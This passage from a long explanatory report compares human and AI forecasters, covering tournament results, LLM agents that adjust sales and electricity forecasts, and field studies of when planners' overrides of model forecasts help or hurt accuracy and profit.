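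The evidence behind these rules is older than the AI models. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) dates the first AI weather models to around 2022, so the Australian comparison tested forecasters against a blend of physics-based ones. Better automated forecasts leave less error for people to remove, which should strengthen the case for not editing the forecasts for later days. DeepMind's results four and five days ahead in the Pacific also support this. But success with hurricane tracks doesn't guarantee good forecasts of rain or frost, as the European AI model's failure on intensity shows. The two services would have to repeat the comparison for each kind of weather, with the new models as the benchmark, to know whether their limits are still right.

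Forecasters at the hurricane center now use AI models as part of their guidance, but do not rely on them alone at any lead time. Brennan told Meszaros that his forecasters use a blend of the best models because every storm presents different challenges.

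## How do people and language models compare in forecasting events?

A forecast of a hurricane's track or a month's sales can be slightly wrong. But OpenAI will either file for a stock-market listing by 15 March or it won't, so for a question like this a forecaster gives a probability. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores

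- (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The average Brier score is a mean squared error, so the algebra of the adjustment slope also applies to probabilities.

A single outcome is very little evidence of whether 80% was a good forecast. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 60%. The first forecaster's average Brier score will be better by only 0.01, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. A tournament can settle that many questions in a few months if they are all about the near future, but the comparison takes ten years if they are about events ten years away.

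Prediction market prices, which people often use as a benchmark, also become less accurate at long range. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. But a long contract ties up the buyer's money. If an event two years away has a 95% chance of happening, a trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay only 86 cents for the contract. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tested this effect in a simulated market with language models as traders. Moving the settlement date from four days to two years away made prices less accurate and cut participation from 74.9% to 16.9%. Paying interest on traders' positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy.

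### Language models against expert forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus has run tournaments between people and bots since 2024. Most of the bots search for news and then ask one or more language models for a forecast. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part, and ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

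The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 70%, and the event happens, the bots score −15. The summer figure in the table comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals |
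|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 tournaments was too small to distinguish from luck, but that doesn't prove the teams were equal. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be as large as 6 points in either direction. Even that would be smaller than the gap in any earlier tournament. The near-tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

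The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, which measures language models against *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate in 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. By July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI were statistically level with the superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the market and forecasting-site questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system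 had done before.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the superforecasters and the latest models had answered none of the same questions, so the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots answered the same questions at the same time, and there too the two groups finished almost level. In another Metaculus contest open to both, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first, according to de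 Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

When a person and a model are equally accurate, averaging their probabilities can still reduce the error. Suppose both have a mean squared error of *V*, and the average product of their errors is *C*. Then E[*Ae*] is *V* − *C* and E[*A*²] is 2*V* − 2*C*, so the adjustment slope is 1/2. The average of the two probabilities has a mean squared error of (*V* + *C*)/2. If both have Brier scores of 0.10 and *C* is 0.08, the average scores 0.09.

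None of these results show whether people do better on near questions or far ones, and there seems to be no published breakdown by time to resolution for the leading systems of 2026. Metaculus breaks its spring results down by question type. The bots did slightly better than the professionals on numerical questions and slightly worse on the others, though the samples were small. The Forecasting Research Institute breaks its results down by question source.

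The questions are also mostly about the near future. All the questions in the spring tournament settled within five months, and an AI system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission. The average time between forecast and outcome was 38 days in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025). The near-tie between people and bots is therefore little evidence of how they compare on questions a year or more away.

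### Changing a market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants receive the current market price and can return it unchanged or give a different probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether their changes improved on the price. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 entrants had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. Without that allowance, if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the usual 5% significance level. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the price.

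An entrant who copied the price would therefore have outscored those 442. Because a system can rank high on market questions by staying close to the price, a high rank on them is weaker evidence of good independent judgment. The entrants may still have known something useful. Their adjustments had slopes below 1/2, and for some of them, a smaller adjustment in the same direction might have improved on the price.

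Language models forecast far worse without access to news or a market price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models that had only their training data on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, which is worse than answering 50% every time, while the final market price scored 0.098. The final price reflected news from after the models' training, but that explains only part of the gap. Each model's score was still 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the market price on the date its training data ended. The models did not have the search tools that tournament bots use, and the newest had training data up to August 2025.

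Some evidence suggests that people can beat a market at very short range. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, one day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. A Republican win there would have widened the gap. About 40% of the gap came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The superforecasters' lead could easily be luck, because there were so few races and polling errors tend to affect many states at once.

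### Epidemics one to four weeks ahead

In an earlier comparison, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Nikos Bosse and colleagues asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths in Germany and Poland one to four weeks ahead. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022) compared the crowd's forecasts with those of two epidemiological models and an ensemble of the models other teams had submitted. The forecasts gave ranges as well as central figures, and the scoring rule penalised both wide ranges and narrow ranges that missed the outcome.

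The human crowd predicted cases better than all the models at every horizon from one to four weeks, although its ranges were too narrow. Two weeks ahead, its score was 11% better than the ensemble's for cases but 26% worse for deaths.

The results differed more clearly between cases and deaths than between near and far weeks. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so the cases already recorded contain much of the information about deaths two weeks later, and a model can estimate the delay from past data. Future cases depend more on how people and governments will react to the outbreak, which the crowd may have judged better than the models. But the comparison covered one winter in two countries, so a few turning points in the epidemic could have determined the result.

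### Forecasts years ahead

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts they had collected from experts in 1988 and 1997. The experts had estimated the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons on the topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

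It is harder for a specialist to forecast better than a statistical rule than to forecast better than a generalist. If 1% of borders change each year, the rule gives every border a 5% chance of changing within 5 years and a 22% chance within 25. A specialist can improve on this only by knowing which borders are more likely to change than others.

Large crowds do well on average over a wide range of horizons. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some of the most consequential areas. An average over a million questions can also hide poor results on the few that run for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*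 (2026) says it is unclear whether crowd platforms' good record on short, well-defined questions carries over to distant, vaguely defined ones, such as when AI will match human abilities in general.

Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by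 September.

Todd's results show a strong bias over this period, but they are weaker evidence about long-range judgment in general. The outcomes weren't independent, because the same rapid progress in AI raised both revenue and benchmark scores. Forecasters who underestimated that progress were likely to get most of the questions wrong.

A simple trend line did well in at least one case. The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated from the past improvement in models' ForecastBench scores and estimated that models would match superforecasters in June 2026 on data-series questions and in August on market questions. By the institute's own measure, models did so in May and July, respectively. Its estimate for all questions together was November, about four months too late.

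### Can a language model make a planner's adjustments?

In 2026, several research groups built systems in which a language model adjusts forecasts for holidays, promotions and other events, as a human planner would.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, tested a language-model agent at the travel company Trip.com on daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, first makes a forecast from past sales. The agent then looks up holidays, finds sales from the same holidays in earlier years, and adjusts the forecast for particular dates. It can't alter the past sales data or TimesFM's original forecast, and it must record its evidence and confidence for every change.

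Sales on this route fall sharply during the Spring Festival. For the 2026 holiday, TimesFM forecast roughly 840 to 1,450 tickets a day (in rescaled units). The agent found that sales during the previous year's holiday were about 350 to 520, and used those figures instead. The table gives average absolute errors and includes, for comparison, Prophet, a statistical program that allows for holidays. The last row is calculated from the errors and dates that Liao and colleagues report.

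| Days being forecast | Prophet | TimesFM | TimesFM with the agent's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival, from two weeks before | 507 | 857 | 102 |
| Spring Festival, from over six weeks before | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| All 126 days from January to early May | 183 | 260 | 186 |
| The 106 days outside the four holidays | 153 | 204 | 205 |

The agent's changes were about as good six weeks ahead as two weeks ahead. That makes sense, because the festival's date is known years in advance and last year's sales are available at both times. Recent news about orders, by contrast, is less useful for forecasts further ahead.

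Over the full 126 days, the agent did no better than Prophet. On ordinary days it didn't improve on TimesFM, which was less accurate than Prophet. Using the agent's figures for the holidays and Prophet's for all other days would have reduced the average error to about 142, so accuracy depended on the starting forecast as well as the agent's changes to it. Liao and colleagues tested the agent on a single route and didn't compare it with a human planner. A planner who copied last year's holiday sales would probably have done nearly as well.

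*JudgeCast* tests a similar idea on more data. Its starting forecast comes from Chronos-2, another general-purpose model, which uses only the past values of the series. The language model also receives related series with written descriptions, such as forecasts of electricity demand or a calendar of shop promotions. For each hour or day, it rates each one's expected effect on a five-point scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. It then adjusts the forecast according to these ratings.

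The system also learns from outcomes, which is hard because a forecast error can have more than one explanation. If a shop sells more than forecast during a promotion on a rainy day, the promotion may have worked better than expected or the rain may have mattered less. *JudgeCast* therefore has the language model produce four alternative sets of ratings after the outcome is known. It tests which of the five sets, including the original, would have adjusted the forecast best, and stores that set for later use if it would have improved the starting forecast.

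The table shows how the adjustments changed the starting forecast's mean squared error.

| Forecast | Horizon | Without stored experience | With stored experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices in five markets | 24 hours | −5% to −28% | −6% to −29% |
| Electricity demand in Austria | 7 days | +16% | −17% |
| Sales at ten shops | 48 days | 0% | −29% |

The language model improved forecasts of prices a day ahead even without experience, but it needed experience to improve forecasts on the two longer tasks. The kind of experience also mattered: when the system stored its past decisions unchanged, keeping only those that had improved the forecast, its squared error for shop sales was 59% higher than with no adjustments.

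These gains are measured against a model that wasn't given the related series, so they overstate the adjuster's advantage. When Chronos-2 received the same series, its squared error fell by 37% for Nordic electricity prices and 67% for German ones, compared with 22% and 29% for *JudgeCast*. The language model was more useful when the extra data were unreliable or Chronos-2 used them badly. *JudgeCast* did better than Chronos-2 in both markets when one of the series was misaligned by 12 hours. In forecasts of UK COVID-19 figures up to 28 days ahead, giving Chronos-2 the extra data raised its squared error by 12%, while *JudgeCast* reduced it by 7%. The seven data sets in the main test are public and end by 2019, so the language model's training data may have included some of the outcomes.

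The paper also examines cases where adjustments to price forecasts failed in PJM, an American electricity market. In some hours the adjustment went in the wrong direction, which was more likely when the system made a large change even though the demand forecasts were only slightly unusual and similar past days had needed corrections in both directions. In other cases the starting forecast was already nearly right and the adjustment made it worse. Similar past days had needed a correction, and nothing in the available data marked this day as an exception. People make both mistakes with sales forecasts too.

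The system also made the one-sided changes mentioned earlier, shifting the whole 24-hour forecast in one direction when the needed correction reversed partway through. Suppose the starting forecast is 5 too low all morning and 5 too high all afternoon. Raising the whole day by 5 makes the morning right but leaves the afternoon 10 too high, so the mean squared error doubles from 25 to 50. In these cases the demand forecasts were unusually high or unusually low all day, so a person with the same data would probably have made the same mistake, unless they also knew, for example, that a large power station was due to restart at noon.

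## Which overrides help, and why do people make the ones that do not?

At four supply-chain companies, lowering a sales forecast made it more accurate on average, while raising one often made it worse. Every forecast was for the next month or week, so the horizon can't explain the difference. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 of these forecasts for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). They also found that larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

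The figures below come from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study. The manufacturers make drugs, food and household products. The retailer is the one whose staff often entered stock levels as forecasts. The errors are absolute percentage errors, and the means leave out the most extreme values.

| Changes | Number | Mean error, model | Mean error, after change | Median error, model | Median error, after change |
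|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast because a miss of the same size counts for more when sales are low. The contrast is smaller in the median errors, and at the manufacturers upward changes reduced the median error too.

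Upward changes also went in the wrong direction more often, so arithmetic explains only part of the contrast. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward ones were in the wrong direction. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%. Its staff did no better than chance when they raised a forecast, though some of them were probably not trying to forecast sales.

Large changes were in the right direction more often than small ones. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size for each company and direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Planners presumably make a large change only when they have solid news. A small change can't do much harm, since adding 3 packs to a forecast adds at most 3 packs of error, but it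 takes up a planner's time for little or no gain. When Fildes and colleagues later analyzed 147,000 forecasts, they confirmed that upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse and that downward changes, particularly large ones, usually helped.

Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, found in the Organon data that experts who stayed closer to the model had smaller errors, which seems to contradict the finding about size. However, they compared experts' average behaviour, whereas Fildes and colleagues compared individual changes. Hard-to-forecast products may also lead to both large disagreements and large errors, whatever the expert does.

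A survey that Franses and Legerstee cite suggests how both findings could be true. Of 42 experts, 20 said they started from the model's forecast. They preferred small changes, which they made because they thought the model had missed recent events in their country. The other 22 ignored the model. Their forecasts tended to be far from the model's month after month, and were more often above it than below. A large change may therefore be a good sign if the planner rarely makes one, but a bad sign if they do so every month.

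### Two experiments on profit

Two field experiments in the car-parts trade tested whether overrides make money, with opposite results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), a retailer's software flagged products for removal from its stores, and the company's buyers could veto each removal. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that they vetoed more than half. For 12 months, the company followed the vetoes on more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

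The vetoes reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the great majority of car parts are mature or in decline.

New products have no sales history for software to learn from, but the buyers could learn about them from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from the dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are failing before independent retailers see any demand, and buyers told the researchers that they often discussed such things with suppliers. This gave the buyers an information advantage, as defined earlier, about sales that may be months or years away.

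The second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), took place at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still made the stocking decision. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software.

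According to its web appendix, the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and compared products whose forecasts merchants could change with products left to the algorithm. The average squared adjustment, after removing a tiny average shift, was 2,361, and the average product of adjustment and model error was 2,065. That gives an adjustment slope of 0.87, far above the values just under 1/2 at Organon. Full overrides achieved 98% of the reduction in squared error that the best fixed weight would have given. Halving the changes, which worked well at Organon, would have reduced the gain by about a sixth.

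The merchants did not do equally well everywhere. The table shows mean squared errors, scaled by the number of stores.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (growth stage) | 5.98 | 2.35 | −61% |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | 0% |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | −29% |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | +23% |

The increase for low-margin products could be due to chance, but the difference between high- and low-margin products probably isn't. "Margin" here means the total a product earned in the previous year, so the merchants did best with the products that mattered most to the company. The top tenth of products accounted for 62% of the margin and 66% of the profit gain from human changes. In three of the four lowest tenths, the changes reduced profit.

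For established products, the merchants' changes left the overall squared error almost unchanged, but they raised profit on the high-margin half and made almost no difference to profit on the rest. Forecasts appear to have become more accurate for the high-margin parts and less accurate for the low-margin ones. These changes roughly cancel in an average of squared errors, but errors on parts that earn almost nothing have little effect on profit. A company that measured only accuracy would have concluded that its merchants added nothing to the forecasts for established products.

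The two experiments had similar results for new products but different results for the rest. One likely reason is that a veto cancels the software's decision, whereas a changed forecast is only one of the algorithm's inputs. A veto could also be wrong only by keeping a product that should have been removed. But the experiments also differed in their software and choice of products, so they don't isolate the effect of changing inputs instead of decisions.

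*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of a large retailer, also found that managers' overrides helped when there was little historical data. They also helped when the environment was uncertain, whereas Revilla and colleagues found the opposite in Chinese online retail at short horizons. "Uncertain" may cover two different situations. Sales are hard to predict when a port has closed, but a manager may have information about the closure that the software lacks. A manager has no such advantage when sales are hard to predict because customers buy at random.

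It is hard to judge an override by the reasons a person gives for it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score more than 55,000 written explanations from a forecasting tournament on sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, but 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. Human raters did worse on the same explanations. They favoured long ones, although length had essentially no relation to the accuracy of a forecast. A manager who approves overrides because they come with long explanations may be making the same mistake.

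### Habit, optimism and targets

Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that at Organon an expert's earlier adjustments had about three times as much weight in predicting the next one as the model's past errors did. This suggests that planners were not responding only to fresh news, which would have made last month's change a poor guide to this month's.

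A lasting event can justify repeated changes, but not for long if the software keeps learning. Suppose a competitor leaves the market and sales rise by 10 packs a month for good. The software closes half of the remaining gap each month, so its next-month forecasts are too low by 10, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25. A planner who adds 10 packs to every forecast reduces the squared error by 100 in the first month and leaves it unchanged in the second. The same change increases the squared error by about 50 in the third month and 75 in the fourth. Over the four months, total squared error is higher than it would have been without the changes, even though the planner was right that sales had risen.

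Planners' optimism shows up mainly in their upward changes. Of the forecasts they raised, 66% at the manufacturers and 83% at the retailer were higher than actual sales. Of the forecasts they lowered, 46% at the manufacturers and 54% at the retailer were too high, which is close to what an unbiased forecaster would get. A planner who hopes for higher sales probably needs stronger evidence to lower a forecast than to raise one, which would also explain why the downward changes were better.

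Sales that arrived later than planners expected do not seem to explain the wrong-sided changes. If planners had been right about the event and wrong about the month, few of them would have been wrong again the following month. But Fildes and colleagues found that 33% of the manufacturers' changes that followed a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, about the same as the overall rate. For upward changes the figure was 43%, well above the usual 34%.

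Forecasters also mix up what they expect to sell with what the company wants to have in stock. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, tested this with 313 people in Australia and the Netherlands, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants saw a target of either 85% or 98.5% for the chance of not running out. Such a target should affect how much the company stocks but not the sales forecast. Participants tended to forecast too high when the target was high, and more so during promotions. Fahimnia and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the target influenced forecasts even when the instructions said to give the most likely value and pay depended on accuracy.

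This error could grow with the horizon. Suppose sales are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A 98.5% target then requires a stock of about 143. If the standard deviation is 40 for a later date, the target requires about 187. A planner who moves a quarter of the way from expected sales towards the required stock would forecast 11 too many in the first case and 22 too many in the second. Nobody seems to have tested whether planners do this more for distant months.

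### Distrust, and giving every forecast the same weight

Seeing a model make a mistake can make people less willing to use it, even when it still forecasts better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which participants who had watched an algorithm forecast were less likely to rely on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

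In six experiments, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. A planner sees errors constantly. With 1,000 products and normally distributed errors, about 46 forecasts a month will miss by more than two standard deviations, even if nothing is wrong with the software.

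Staff sometimes have good reason to distrust the software. At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate than the software's forecast. For the forecasts that staff raised, this "no change" rule had a mean error of 28%, slightly lower than the software's, but the staff's own figures were much less accurate than either.

A planner who judges a model by the size of its errors can be misled by the forecast horizon. If sales wander with no level to return to, even the best possible forecast will typically miss by about 3.5 times as much at twelve months as at one month. The model will look worst in the far months, but the planner's own forecasts may be even worse there.

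People seem to resist an algorithm's advice less when they contribute to its forecast. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a beverage vending-machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which drinks to stock. Workers were generally reluctant to follow the advice, but became more willing once the algorithm used their own forecasts as an input.

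Even planners who trust the model may give its forecast the wrong weight when they combine it with their own. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, showed people online an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants tended to take a weighted average of the algorithm's figure and their own, using the same weight whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. They therefore adjusted the algorithm's figure too little when they had valuable information and too much when they had none, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

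Suppose a planner handles five products and has information the model lacks about one of them: its sales will be 20 higher than the model's forecast. For the other four, the model's forecast is the best available. The planner's own estimates reflect this information but also have random errors with a variance of 144. If the planner leaves all five forecasts alone, the average avoidable squared error is 80. Averaging the planner's estimate with the model's for every product reduces it to 56. Adding 20 to the forecast for the one product and leaving the others alone reduces it to zero.

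Averaging the expert's forecast with the model's, which helped at every horizon at Organon, is a policy of giving each forecast a fixed weight. It is a good policy for a company that can't tell which changes contain real information, though a company that can should do better than this.

Fixed weighting also works poorly for a set of twelve monthly forecasts, because a planner's knowledge is rarely equally useful for every month. For the hypothetical planner who hears of orders early, the best weights were 0.67 at one month and 0.10 at twelve. Using a weight of 0.5 for both produces a squared error that is 2.5 higher in month one and 8 higher in month twelve than the best weights would.

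Balakrishnan and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. Showing participants which information the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it worked. Having them use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast cut it by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect the second result. If people forecast the total afresh, their forecast includes the random error in how they read the whole sales history. Asking them only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacks avoids most of that error.

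### Bonuses and late lessons

Franses and Legerstee thought the Organon experts gave their own views too much weight at six months, the horizon tied to the experts' bonus, but the evidence for this was weak. Their 2011 paper allows a more direct check, since it reports that the typical gap between the experts' forecasts and the model's was about 31% at one month and 32% at six. The bonus may still have changed which forecasts the experts altered, but it doesn't seem to have made them move much further from the model.

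A badly designed bonus could easily encourage meaningless overrides. Suppose a company pays an expert every time the expert's forecast is closer to the outcome than the model's. An expert who knows nothing will never be paid for leaving the model's forecast alone, but has about a one-in-two chance of being paid after adding a single unit to it. If the company instead pays for the total reduction in squared error and charges for increases, meaningless changes lose the expert money on average.

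*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* also found that overrides harmed performance when stakeholder pressure and misaligned incentives influenced managers' decisions. Such pressure could be strongest at the horizon other departments use for their budgets, even if planners have no special knowledge about that horizon.

There is some evidence that planners unlearn bad habits when they see the results. *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) compared the forecasts of 21 pharmaceutical experts in 21 countries with those of a statistical program over a year. In September 2007 the experts received feedback on their behaviour and training in how the program worked. According to the version published in 2014, their forecasts over the next three months stayed closer to the program's and became substantially more accurate.

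That is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the training, or either from a change in the market. Feedback also doesn't always work. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making unnecessary changes while a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

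At long horizons, people can repeat a mistake many times before they get feedback. A planner who starts in January and is too optimistic about sales a year ahead will make the same mistake in twelve monthly forecasts before seeing the first outcome. With next-month forecasts, the planner can learn of the mistake after making it once.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Research on people working with AI in other tasks has found a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also lost accuracy on decisions but gained on tasks that involved creating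 something, such as writing.

Giving the two forecasts fixed weights could produce that pattern. Suppose an AI has a mean squared error of 10, a person has 40, and their errors are independent. The average of their forecasts has an error of 12.5, which is better than the person's but worse than the AI's. If the person's error were 20, the average would have an error of 7.5 and beat both. So as AI systems improve, averaging the two forecasts equally can become less accurate than using the AI's alone, even if the person's judgment hasn't changed.

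Doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone is a demanding standard, since a company may not know in advance which of them is better. The experiments in the review also predate the recent improvement in AI forecasting, so the AI would now outperform the person in more of the tasks. But the spare-parts merchants improved on an algorithm by using facts it didn't have, which is impossible in an experiment that gives the person and the AI the same information.

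*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and receives an AI's recommendation, but may combine the two imperfectly. The benefit depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. One possible error is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping information as independent. For example, a planner notices a jump in last month's sales and expects a strong year. The model also forecasts a strong year because of the same jump. If the planner takes this as confirmation and raises the forecast further, the planner has counted the jump twice.

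*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people who checked facts with help from an AI. When people responded too little to the AI, they did so more because they overestimated their own accuracy than because they underestimated the AI's. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and very little from showing people the prediction.

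Applied to forecasts, that rule would send most of the long-range ones to people, because a model's uncertainty usually grows with the horizon. That could be a mistake, because people can't look up next year's sales the way a fact-checker can look for evidence when the AI is uncertain. De Silva and Thesmar's earnings models were less accurate two years ahead than one year ahead, and the analysts' accuracy fell even further. A model's uncertainty is a reason to ask a person only if the person is likely to have information the model lacks, as the parts buyers did about new products.

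## How should override rights be set for each horizon?

An organisation can restrict what a planner may enter, or it can accept any change and then decide how much of it to use. *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts* (Goodwin, 2002) separates voluntary integration, where the person decides how to combine judgment with the model's forecast, from mechanical integration, where a formula combines them. Most tests of either kind used forecasts for the next month or week, so for more distant months an organisation has to rely largely on its own records, which contain very few outcomes.

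### Rules about what a planner may enter

The mildest rule is to require a reason for each override. Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) reports an experiment in which forecasters were more accurate when they had to record a reason for changing the model's forecast, and also when the model's forecast stood unless they explicitly asked to change it. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) reports that requiring a reason discouraged unnecessary changes but not useful ones.

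A third method, asking people how much to change the algorithm's forecast instead of asking for a new one, worked less well. Balakrishnan and colleagues had more success with a similar request, but they also told people to base the change only on information the algorithm lacked.

Written reasons are of little use later if nobody can sort them. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software with a notes field, but the forecasters couldn't explain their past changes from their notes. Fildes and colleagues suggest having forecasters pick a reason from a list. A company could then check, for example, whether changes for promotions work better than changes for the weather.

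Small changes often go in the wrong direction, so a company might also ban them. Goodwin and colleagues tested a ban on 130 business students in Sydney, who forecast a product's sales one month ahead for 41 months in a row. A supermarket promotion was due in nine of those months, and the model's forecast did not account for it. In seven others, the students saw only rumours or managers' hunches. One group could change any forecast. In a second group, the software rejected changes of up to 31 or 51 units, depending on how erratic the sales were. A third group could also change any forecast, but the software warned them if they altered one when no promotion was due or left one alone when a promotion was due.

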